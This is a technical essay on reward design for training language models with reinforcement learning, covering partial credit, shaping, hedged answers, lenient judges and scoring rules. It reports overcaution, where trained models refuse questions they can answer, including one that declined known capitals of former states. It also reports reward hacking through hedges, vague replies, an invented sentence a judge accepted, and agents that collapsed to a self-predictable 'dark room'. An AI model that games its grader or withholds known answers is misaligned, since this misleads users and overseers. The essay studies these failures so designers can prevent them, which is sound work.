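*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses when partial credit leads the policy away from complete answers. Its analysis starts with a simple policy that gives each possible output a score, called a logit, and chooses outputs with higher logits more often. Training changes each logit at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The logit of a common but mediocre output can therefore rise faster than that of a rare but excellent one.

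For example, suppose a policy produces one fully correct output 1% of the time and one half-correct output 30% of the time, with the rest of the probability spread thinly over many wrong outputs. The average reward is 0.16 with partial credit and 0.01 without it:

| Output | Probability | Logit change, half credit | Logit change, binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 1% | +0.0084 | +0.0099 |
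| Half correct | 30% | +0.102 | −0.003 |

With half credit, the logit of the half-correct output rises about twelve times as fast as that of the fully correct output. Because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one, the fully correct output becomes less likely, even though it has the highest reward. With the binary reward, the fully correct output becomes more likely.

Shang and colleagues prove that this decline can continue until the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time. The gradient is then close to zero, so the policy is very slow to move away from that output. The rarer the best output is at the start, the longer the delay, with no upper limit. In a simulation with rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the others, the policy settled on the mediocre output and stayed there. When they lowered the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy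 moved directly to the best output, so the original rewards had slowed learning even though they ranked the outputs correctly.

The proof assumes that the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one and that its reward is above the initial average. It also assumes that the outputs are unrelated, so training on one does not directly raise the logit of another. If the two outputs share features, as when the mediocre one is a program that needs a one-line fix, learning it may help with the best one. If their features conflict, as when the program is built on the wrong algorithm, the policy may never reach the best one.

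The idea was tested on a language model by training Qwen3 1.7B with GRPO on ordinary user requests with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. Each dataset used a single pair of constraints throughout. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward led it to learn both. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards usually worked well.

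For some pairs with very unequal starting rates, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, even when learning failed with the binary reward. The starting rates are therefore a useful warning sign but not a reliable rule, because a constraint that a model rarely meets may still be easy to learn.

Once the policy always meets the easier constraint, the only rewards left are 0.5 and 1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, these give the same advantages as 0 and 1, so the two schemes train the policy identically from then on. A policy that remains stuck must therefore have nearly stopped meeting the harder constraint before that point.

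### The share of tests passed

In programming, the usual form of partial credit is the pass rate, the share of unit tests that a program passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared it with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. They trained three models on about 3,500 problems with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL anchor. The table gives the share of 403 new problems that each model solved in a single attempt, and the share that it solved at least once in 16 attempts:

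| Model and algorithm | One attempt: binary | One attempt: pass rate | 16 attempts: binary | 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward brought no reliable gain. With 16 attempts, models trained on it scored about two percentage points lower in all four comparisons. Each gap is only about eight problems, but the consistency suggests that these models may produce a narrower range of solutions.

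Under GRPO, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning for the first model, but the run with the binary reward caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division enlarges small differences in pass rate when few programs pass every test. By the end of GRPO training, the two versions of this model had the same result, solved or failed, on 97% of the training problems, so partial credit had not enabled the model to solve a new class of problems.

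Two refinements did not help either. Giving harder tests more weight gave 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. Using the pass rate as the reward for the first third of training and the binary reward afterwards gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as the binary reward alone.

The pass rate did give many programs partial credit. In groups whose rewards differed, 47% of the programs scored strictly between 0 and 1. To test whether this partial credit moved the model toward correct solutions, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the 16 rollouts passed every test. They obtained a correct solution to each from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and measured how a single update would change the trained model's probability of writing that solution. On most problems, the probability barely changed, because some rollouts in the group pushed it up and others pushed it down.

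One example asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries of a given grid, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the entries together and then divided by each entry in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became so large that it ran out of time. Another program was closer to a working method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so training reinforced the first program and discouraged the second. In 57% of the 392 problems, an unsuitable program scored above the group's average while a fixable one scored below it.

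That percentage depends on which programs DeepSeek-R1 judged fixable. The model compared each program with one reference solution and could count a different core algorithm as unsuitable, although a problem may have several good algorithms. The probability measurement also tracks only one correct solution. Both analyses may therefore miss some progress, but the benchmark results do not depend on them.

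### Partial credit for failed counterexamples

A scheme can have unwanted effects even if it ensures that partial success never earns more than the main goal. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained models to disprove false mathematical claims, which they made by removing one condition from a true theorem. For example, removing the condition "prime" from "every prime number above 2 is odd" gives the claim "every whole number above 2 is odd", which 4 disproves.

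A program checks whether the proposed example meets the remaining conditions and whether it contradicts the conclusion. The "dense" reward combines five parts:

- 0.25 times the share of remaining conditions met
- 0.65 for contradicting the conclusion
- 0.10 for the right format
- −0.30 for giving up by replying "NONE"
- −1 for an expression that the program cannot read

The "sparse" reward keeps only two parts, 1 for contradicting the conclusion and −1 for an unreadable expression. For the claim about odd numbers, the formulas give:

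| Response | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (a valid counterexample) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 (even, but not above 2) | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 (above 2, but odd) | 0.35 | 0 |
| "NONE" | −0.20 | 0 |
| Unreadable expression | about −1 | −1 |

In the dense scheme, a correctly formatted example that meets every condition but does not contradict the conclusion earns 0.35, while one that contradicts the conclusion earns at least 0.75. This gap keeps training from favoring examples like 5, which are easy to find but do not contradict the conclusion. The sparse reward is less strict than it looks, because it gives full marks to 2, which contradicts the conclusion but breaks a condition. This mattered little in practice, since only about 9% of the sparse model's test responses were of this kind.

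However, the bound does not cover giving up. Under the dense reward, a wrong example that is readable and correctly formatted earns 0.10 to 0.35, while answering "NONE" earns −0.20. This is reasonable during training because every claim there is false, but "NONE" is the right response to a true theorem.

Zouak and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 1,000 counterexamples, after which it no longer recognised any true theorem when given the training prompt. They then trained it with GRPO. The results for the two rewards are averages over four runs:

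| Training | Valid counterexamples | True theorems recognised, training prompt | True theorems recognised, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| Dense reward | 49% | 33% | 71% |
| Sparse reward | 46% | 66% | 75% |

Models trained with the two rewards were about equally good at finding counterexamples, but with the training prompt, the sparse model recognised twice as many true theorems. When the prompt asked directly whether a theorem was true, the gap shrank to four points and reversed in one of the four runs. This suggests that the dense model could often tell that a theorem was true but kept proposing counterexamples when given the training prompt. In the run analysed, the sparse model replied "NONE" to only 10% of false claims, compared with 2% for the dense model, so it was not simply giving up on every claim.

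Zouak and colleagues blame the partial credit that the dense reward gave for conditions met, but that reward also penalized giving up. Without the partial credit, a wrong example would still earn 0.30 more than "NONE". The partial credit adds at most 0.25. Separating the effects of the credit and the penalty would require a run that removes only one of them.

The penalty for unreadable expressions is a more likely cause of the sparse model's abstentions than the one they give, which is that a wrong example and "NONE" both score 0. That tie gives no reason to give up, because an attempt might succeed. But the fine-tuned model produced unreadable expressions 18% of the time, and at that rate "NONE" scored higher on average than an attempt with less than an 18% chance of contradicting the conclusion. Under the dense reward, even a hopeless attempt with the same risk averaged about −0.10 or better,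 still above the −0.20 for giving up.

### Valid steps in failed proofs

Formal proofs allow credit for individual steps because the proof checker Lean can examine each one. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives every tactic a score of 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05. The faulty tactic gets −0.1, and so do all later tactics, because they build on an invalid step.

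Training subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which names the command. If one of four proofs succeeds, this extra term is +0.75 for tactics in the successful proof, −0.30 for those before an error and −0.35 for the rest. A valid step in a failed proof gets a smaller penalty but never a bonus, so training gives little incentive to fill a proof with valid steps that don't advance it.

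Kim and Yun trained a 7-billion-parameter model, STP-Lean, on 10,000 problems. The table shows how many test problems it solved within 32 or 64 attempts. The test problems come from MiniF2F (competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate problems).

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Whole-proof reward only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
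| With tactic scores, −0.1 for all failed tactics | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| With tactic scores, −0.05 and −0.1 | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

The full method beat the whole-proof reward in three of the four columns and tied it in the other. But the version with equal penalties, which gives no credit for valid steps in failed proofs, achieved most of the MiniF2F gain, so that gain probably came mainly from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic. Distinguishing valid steps from faulty ones helped by about one point on ProofNet and had mixed effects on MiniF2F. A model trained on tactic scores alone solved only 56.8% of MiniF2F problems within 64 attempts.

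A step can also be valid without being useful. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation and then called a tactic for integer arithmetic that could not handle the remaining goal. Only this last tactic would get the larger penalty, although the whole approach was unproductive.

The time limit on proof checking also creates a small loophole. If Lean takes more than 15 seconds to check a proof, Kim and Yun set its tactic scores to 0, which is higher than the −0.05 or −0.1 they give when a proof fails within the limit. A policy could in principle reduce its penalties by writing proofs that are slow to check.

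### Shaping rewards without changing the goal

There is an older way to reward progress that comes with a guarantee. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state a potential Φ, a number that indicates how promising the state is. Each move then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

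where γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. For a coding agent, the potential could be the share of tests that the current program passes. With ten tests and γ = 1, repairing one test earns 0.1 and breaking it again costs 0.1. A plain bonus for each repair would instead reward an agent for breaking and repairing the same test over and over.

With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If the potential is zero at the end of every attempt, this total is the same for all attempts from the same starting point, so the shaping cannot change which policies are best.

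Ordinary partial credit does not meet this condition. A finished program that passes seven of ten tests keeps its reward of 0.7, whereas a potential-based scheme would subtract the 0.7 at the end. Such a scheme has no effect if the algorithm scores only whole outputs, as standard GRPO does, because the scheme adds the same constant to every rollout and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

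Kim and Yun use potential-based shaping to explain their tactic scores but do not claim its guarantee. They show that the scores in any one proof can be written as differences in potential, but they derive the potentials backwards from those scores. The same starting state can therefore have different potentials in different proofs, while the guarantee requires a single potential for each state.

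*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how normalization can make a seemingly harmless shaping reward the main influence on training. The agents played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks with up to 50 steps per attempt. At each step, the agent predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The shaping reward was 0.1 times the change in score from the previous step. Over a whole attempt, it could add or remove at most 0.1 points, compared with 10 for completing the task. The 1999 guarantee does not apply because the potential, here the prediction score, depends on the policy's own predictions.

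The training code pooled up to 200 steps from four attempts and divided by the standard deviation of the step rewards. When all four attempts fail, most of the variation can come from the shaping reward, and the division cancels its coefficient just as it cancels the size of an abstention credit. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages reached 7 to 9 in every case, and all three runs ended with success rates of at most 1%. Without the division, the shaping reward contributed only about 0.1.

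The collapsed agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable. They predicted every observation correctly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. The "dark room" in the title is an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprises would not simply stay in an empty, dark room. Wang then evaluated several versions of Qwen3 4B on 140 games:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
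| GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 0.7% |
| The same, ignoring groups where every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still did not measurably help. Runs with PPO, RLOO and another algorithm that does not divide within groups also avoided the collapse. Random shaping rewards with the same variance lowered success in tests during training to about 23%, but not to zero. Amplified noise is therefore harmful by itself, but complete collapse seems to require a reward the policy can learn to control.

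This evidence comes from one researcher, one family of models and mostly single runs. Predicting observations is also a side task, whereas passing more tests is at least related to writing a correct program. Li and colleagues' pass-rate runs used the same kind of division and did not collapse, so amplification seems most dangerous when the policy can earn the extra reward without getting closer to the goal.

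### Checks for a designer

Before training, a designer can run the actual reward code on outputs that take little effort: an empty program, a constant answer, an unreadable expression, a refusal, and an output that makes the checker time out. None of these should score higher than an honest attempt does on average at the policy's current success rate. Suppose a program must print "yes" or "no", and 60% of the tests expect "no". A program that always prints "no" scores 0.6. An honest attempt that is fully correct 40% of the time and otherwise passes a tenth of the tests averages only 0.46, and would have to be fully correct about 56% of the time to match the constant answer. The designer can fix this by, for example, pairing each test that expects "yes" with one that expects "no" and giving credit only when the program passes both, so that the constant answer scores zero.

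The designer can next check how often the starting policy fully succeeds. If most groups already contain both successes and failures, a binary reward provides a training signal, and partial credit may only distort it. If full successes are rare, the designer can look at which parts the partly correct outputs get right. If nearly all of them meet the same easy constraint, the policy may learn to meet only that one.

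It also helps to read some failed outputs and judge whether the higher-scoring ones are easier to fix. In the study by Li and colleagues, 318 of the 392 groups contained both fixable and unsuitable programs. In 36% of these 318 groups, an unsuitable program passed more tests than any fixable one.

Designers can check whether a small bonus dominates the update by printing the advantages as well as the rewards, especially for groups with no full success. During training, they should plot the rate of full success separately, because partial credit alone can raise the average reward. The evaluation should also include cases where declining is correct, such as true theorems for a model trained to find counterexamples. If the partial score keeps rising while full success stalls, designers can switch to the binary reward, as long as some rollouts still succeed completely.

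## Hedged answers and graders that pay for them

Clever wording does little to help a model pass unit tests or proof checkers. But when the answer is a phrase or a sentence, a model can gain credit by wording it so that few graders would mark it wrong.

Take the question of which city hosted the 1976 Winter Olympics. Suppose a model gives Innsbruck, the correct answer, a probability of 0.5, Grenoble 0.3 and Sapporo 0.2. "Innsbruck, but I'm only about half sure" is an honest expression of doubt. It commits to one city, so it can turn out wrong, and the doubt it states matches the model's own. Hedging avoids that commitment, usually in one of these ways:

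- naming several answers: "Innsbruck or Grenoble"
- answering too vaguely to be wrong: "a city near the Alps"
- attaching a disclaimer to a guess: "I don't know, but perhaps Innsbruck"

Wording alone doesn't determine whether a hedge is useful. "Innsbruck or Grenoble" may be the most useful reply for someone who can look up both, but "only about half sure" is uninformative if the model adds it to every answer. In training, hedging becomes a problem when the grader gives a hedged answer as much credit as a plain one.

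### When naming several answers pays

The table gives the average score for naming the one, two or three most likely cities. A wrong reply scores 0 under the first three scoring rules and −1 under the last.

| Cities named | Any match counts | F1 score | Credit divided by number of answers | Divided credit, −1 if none match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
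| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the grader accepts any match, each extra city the model names raises its expected score. Naming all three earns a full point, so "I don't know" can't be the better reply if abstaining earns less than 1.

Dividing the credit by the number of answers removes this incentive. The expected credit for a list is then the average of its answers' probabilities, which is never higher than the probability of its most likely answer. The list ties with that single answer only when all its entries are equally likely.

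That argument no longer holds once the grader deducts points for errors. In the last column, Innsbruck alone earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while the top two cities earn 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, because naming a second city makes the penalty less likely. The grader has to divide the penalty as well as the credit. It can do this by scoring each named city separately, 1 if right and −λ if wrong, and averaging the scores. With λ = 1, the top two cities then earn −0.2, so the single answer is better again.

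### Word overlap as a reward

F1 combines precision, the share of the named answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that are named. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A list of two with one right answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 2/3. Adding a second answer raises the expected score whenever it is more than half as likely to be right as the first. A third answer has to be more than a third as likely as the first two together. Here that means a probability above 0.27, so adding Sapporo would not raise the expected score.

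Most overlap scores count words instead of answers, so the incentive to hedge depends on punctuation. "Innsbruck or Grenoble" has three words, so its F1 is 0.5 and its average score only 0.40. "Innsbruck, Grenoble" keeps its F1 of 2/3. ROUGE-L, a score developed for summaries, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Its F1 version gives these lists the same scores. Its recall version gives full credit to any reply that contains the reference, no matter how much else is in it, so it has the same flaw as counting any match.

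Overlap scores can also reward vague answers. Suppose the reference is "April 1912" and the model knows only the year. Answering "1912" gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 score of 0.67. Adding a month raises the score to 1 if the month is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong. The model therefore scores higher on average by leaving out the month when even the most likely month has less than a one-in-three chance of being right.

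Zhou and colleagues used a word-overlap score as part of their reward for questions about dates, so this design choice does come up in practice. In the Olympics example, listing several answers gains only 0.03 points under F1, compared with ten times as much under the any-match rule. A policy also can't learn to list answers if none of its rollouts contain a list.

### Disclaimers and separate scores for hedged answers

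Adding a disclaimer to a guess raises the expected reward when the grader first searches the reply for the right answer and, if it finds none, counts the reply as an abstention. "I don't know, but perhaps Innsbruck" then earns 1 if Innsbruck is right, which has probability *p*, and the abstention credit *a* if it is wrong. If *p* and *a* are both 0.5, the expected reward is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for either a plain answer or a plain "I don't know".

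In a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman discussed how to reward expressions of doubt. Berkeley News covered the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he argued that worked examples can teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that it takes reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He also said this was difficult because OpenAI's reward models learned from rankings of pairs of answers, so they predicted which answer was better but gave little indication of how much better. The confidence a model needs before it should answer depends on the gaps between scores, so a ranking cannot set it.

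Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and suggested what is in effect a three-value reward: very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for errors. Goldberg added that this is "not easy to get right".

A scheme can also score hedged answers separately from plain ones. For example, a plain answer might earn 1 if right and −1 if wrong, an answer marked as doubtful 0.6 if right and −0.2 if wrong, and "I don't know" 0. If *p* is the model's chance of being right, the doubtful form averages 0.8*p* − 0.2, which is the best choice when *p* is between 0.25 and about 0.67. Below that range the model does best to abstain, and above it to answer plainly, so a reader can use the disclaimer to judge how likely the answer is to be right. With more levels of doubt, the scheme approaches a reward for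 a stated probability.

### What a lenient judge teaches

A model does not need to hedge if the grader accepts its wrong answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". They graded the answers with an answer key in some runs and with another language model as judge in others. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was right and accepted it if the estimate was above a cutoff.

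If a judge rejects a share *r* of the right answers and accepts a share *w* of the wrong ones, the average reward for an answer is (1 − *r*)*p* + *w*(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to *a* and solving for *p* gives the policy's actual threshold, (*a* − *w*) ÷ (1 − *r* − *w*). The table applies this formula to one judge, Qwen3.5 9B, at several cutoffs on PopQA. The last three columns show the trained models' results on new questions.

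| Model, share of its answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Actual threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 70% | 10% | 33% | 0.30 | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen, 48% | 28% | 5% | 0.67 | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| Qwen, 35% | 47% | 2% | 0.94 | 35% | 2% | 63% |
| Llama, 80% | 13% | 49% | 0.03 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Llama, 64% | 26% | 18% | 0.57 | 68% | 6% | 26% |
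| Llama, 37% | 56% | 2% | above 1 | 38% | 0.4% | 61% |

The rows with 70% and 80% acceptance use the natural cutoff of 0.5. At that cutoff, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the intended threshold of 0.5 fell to 0.03 for Llama, which almost never abstained. Raising the cutoff restored abstention. The formula is only a guide, because it assumes that the judge errs equally often on every question. At the strictest cutoff, it implies that answering is never worthwhile on average, yet Llama still answered 39% of the questions, presumably those on which the judge seldom rejected its answers.

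Raising the credit for "I don't know" instead led to less abstention than the formula implies. Yue and Vance set the credit to 0.85, left the cutoff at 0.5, and dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation so that the size of the credit would matter. By the formula, the threshold should have risen above 0.9 for both models. But Qwen abstained on only 17% of new questions and Llama on 5%, compared with 38% and 15% when an answer key did the grading.

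The likely reason is that a judge tends to give the same verdict each time it sees the same answer. A wrong answer that it always accepts gets a full point, so no credit below 1 makes abstaining better on that question. A stricter cutoff can take that point away. Yue and Vance conclude that a higher credit for abstaining can't replace a stricter judge. The mechanism supports this better than the data do, because they tested one credit on one dataset, with one or two runs per setting. Leaving out the division also made the KL anchor stronger relative to the reward than in the runs with stricter cutoffs. When OLMo-2 13B was the judge instead, Llama abstained as often as it did with the answer key.

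A strict grader can train a model to withhold answers it knows on one type of question, with little sign of this in the overall rates. The training set contained 12 questions about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and the strictest Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama declined to answer 98% of the 187 questions of this type outside the training set whose answers it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named the right capital in 94% of these cases. With a grader about as lenient as the answer key, changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers raised the refusal rate for such questions from 5% to 90%, while overall abstention stayed between 6% and 8%.

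Yue and Vance also trained without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 samples agreed on it. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over six pairs of model and dataset, this method scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key. It fell 3.4 points short for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model's samples often agreed on a wrong answer. Developers therefore still need some labelled questions to choose the cutoff.

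### Credit for content that is missing

Vague answers are a particular problem when a judge grades with a rubric, a list of criteria each worth points. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge awarded the points anyway.

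To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered these rates by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting the generic statements. Some of the remaining credit may have been deserved because the deletions were incomplete, but probably not most of it.

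The deletion test measures the judges, not what a model learns from them. Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3 8B with each judge. The training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The training judges kept giving credit for missing content throughout, though other grading errors may have contributed to the decline.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked how often a judge gave credit that stronger judges would have withheld. With a weak judge on medical tasks, this rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, for policies of three sizes. A judge's error rate before training can therefore greatly understate its error rate later in training.

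Fan and Yoon address this by asking the judge for three scores per criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three sets the credit, so a response with nothing in it can't earn points for sounding suitable. The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, by 6 to 20 points over GRPO with a fixed judge. The method also rewrites the rubric during training and adds a second reward, so the gain does not show how much the three scores contribute.

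### Does hedging spread?

A hedge is a form of answer that fits almost any question, and the results of Yue and Vance suggest that models easily carry a rewarded form over to new questions. When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the effect on new questions was only about 9% of the effect in training. But when a grader rewarded wrong answers for being at least five words long, answers to new questions also got longer in all eight runs. In one run without a KL anchor, a smaller model replied to 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

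Few experiments count hedges directly. The pseudonymous blogger kalomaze did so in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness* while training Qwen3 8B on questions about real and invented researchers, separating replies that said the invented person was made up from replies that voiced doubt but answered as if the person existed. The learned reward favoured doubt about invented people and confidence about real ones. In early attempts, with unequal numbers of real and invented people and an uncapped reward, the model became more likely to deny knowing real people. This is one person's account of a few runs, but it shows why an evaluation should track hedges and refusals separately, on questions with and without an answer.

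Another approach is to penalize hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image captioners, counts ambiguous phrases and penalizes those beyond an allowance that depends on the caption's length. Each extra phrase multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five reduce it to about 0.61. An extra phrase still increases the final reward if it raises the underlying reward by more than about 10.5%. The penalty is the same whether or not the hedge reflects real uncertainty. If scores could be negative, the rule would favor hedging, because multiplying a score of −1 by 0.61 makes the penalty smaller.

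### Answers the verifier cannot decide

Sometimes a verifier can't determine whether an answer is right, for example when it uses a name missing from the reference list. The usual choice is to score it as wrong, which raises the threshold for answering. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, Yue and Vance's answer key rejected 37–39% of right answers because the strings did not match. With a credit of 0.5 for abstaining, answering then scores higher on average only when *p* is above about 0.81. Llama trained with this key abstained on 70% of new questions and scored slightly lower than before training. Four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, those four models were right on 4% of questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model, so they had not only stopped answering but also lost knowledge.

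Dropping the undecided rollout avoids penalizing a right answer, but it also lets bad answers escape a penalty. Suppose a group has two correct answers, five wrong ones and one that the verifier cannot read. Under a binary reward, dropping the unreadable answer leaves each wrong answer with an advantage of −0.63, while the unreadable one gets no advantage. Training then discourages clear errors but not garbled ones. Dropping the whole question removes that asymmetry but biases the training set towards answers that are easy to check, such as single numbers.

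A second check that looks only at rejected answers can recover right answers but can't catch wrong ones that the first grader accepted. Suppose a judge re-examines every answer that the NQ-open key rejects, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 33% of the wrong ones, as the Qwen judge did for Qwen's answers on PopQA. If the key accepts no wrong answers, the two checks together accept about 96% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones. The threshold then falls from 0.81 to about 0.27, well below the intended 0.5. The second grader should therefore be strict, and it should also re-examine a sample of the accepted answers.

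### Closing the loopholes

Requiring one answer in a fixed field stops a model from getting credit for candidate answers scattered through its working. The grader must also reject a field that holds two answers. Yue and Vance's key accepted any reply containing the reference as a whole phrase, so "Innsbruck, Grenoble" would have passed if either city was the reference. Their prompt asked for a few words and they capped replies at 32 tokens, which limits lists but doesn't rule them out. Rewarding a format can also lead to other shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports models that gave the answer early without detailed reasoning, or put their reasoning outside the required tags.

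A fixed abstention phrase works best if it has to be the whole reply. Yue and Vance counted any reply that began with "I don't know" or a close variant as an abstention, and such a rule lets a model add an ungraded guess after the phrase. But a fixed phrase trains the model to express doubt in only one way, which is a poor fit for long answers where only one claim is uncertain.

Strict matching handles lists and vague answers, but the NQ-open runs show how much harm it can do. The rule-based check that Wei and colleagues tried had a similar effect. Strict matching is safest for numbers and multiple-choice options. For names, the reference should list many accepted forms, and the grader should still reject replies that contain anything else.

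Audits catch errors that the grading rules miss, provided that the auditor is not the judge that gives the reward. Yue and Vance used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to audit answers against the references, and human annotators agreed with it on 93% of the items they could settle. An audit should sample credited answers to find hedges and lucky guesses, and rejected answers to find any that were wrongly rejected. It should also sort rejections by kind of question, which would have exposed the problem with former capitals before training began. For rubric judges, developers can easily copy Fan and Yoon's deletion test, which removes the required content from a credited response and grades it again to see whether it loses the points. Developers need to repeat these audits during training because the policy keeps producing new kinds of answer that the judge misgrades.

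## Rewarding a stated confidence instead of an abstention

A developer can also leave "I don't know" out of training. The model answers every question and adds a number *c* between 0 and 1, its stated probability that the answer is right. After training, the application shows the answer if *c* is above a threshold *t* and otherwise replies "I don't know". The same model could serve a quiz game that might set *t* to 0.2 and a medical service that might set it to 0.95. A three-value reward builds one threshold into the training, which is why Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty.

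The design is only as good as the stated confidence, so training has to reward accurate confidence as well as right answers.

### Why the Brier score favours the truth

Glenn Brier proposed the usual measure in 1950, for checking weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With *c* = 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, and lower is better. Subtracting the score from 1 turns it into a reward. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

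1 − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* = *p*. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.76 if it states a confidence of 0.6 and 0.67 if it states 0.9.

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking scores lack it. Suppose a right answer earned *c* points and a wrong one 1 − *c*. The same model would average 0.52 points if it stated a confidence of 0.6 and 0.60 points if it stated 1, so it would learn to claim certainty.

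### An average over every threshold

One can derive the Brier score from three-value rewards, such as those RLEC reaches at the end of its training, which are 1 − *t* for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t* for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*.

Now let the stated confidence make the choice at every threshold. A model that states 0.7 answers at all thresholds below 0.7 and abstains at the rest. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, its average score is

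∫₀ᶜ (*p* − *t*) d*t* = *pc* − *c*²/2

This average is highest at *c* = *p*. A model that overstates its confidence also answers at thresholds above *p*, where answering loses points, and one that understates it abstains at some thresholds where answering would have gained points. With *p* = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average of 0.18, and stating 0.9 gives 0.135.

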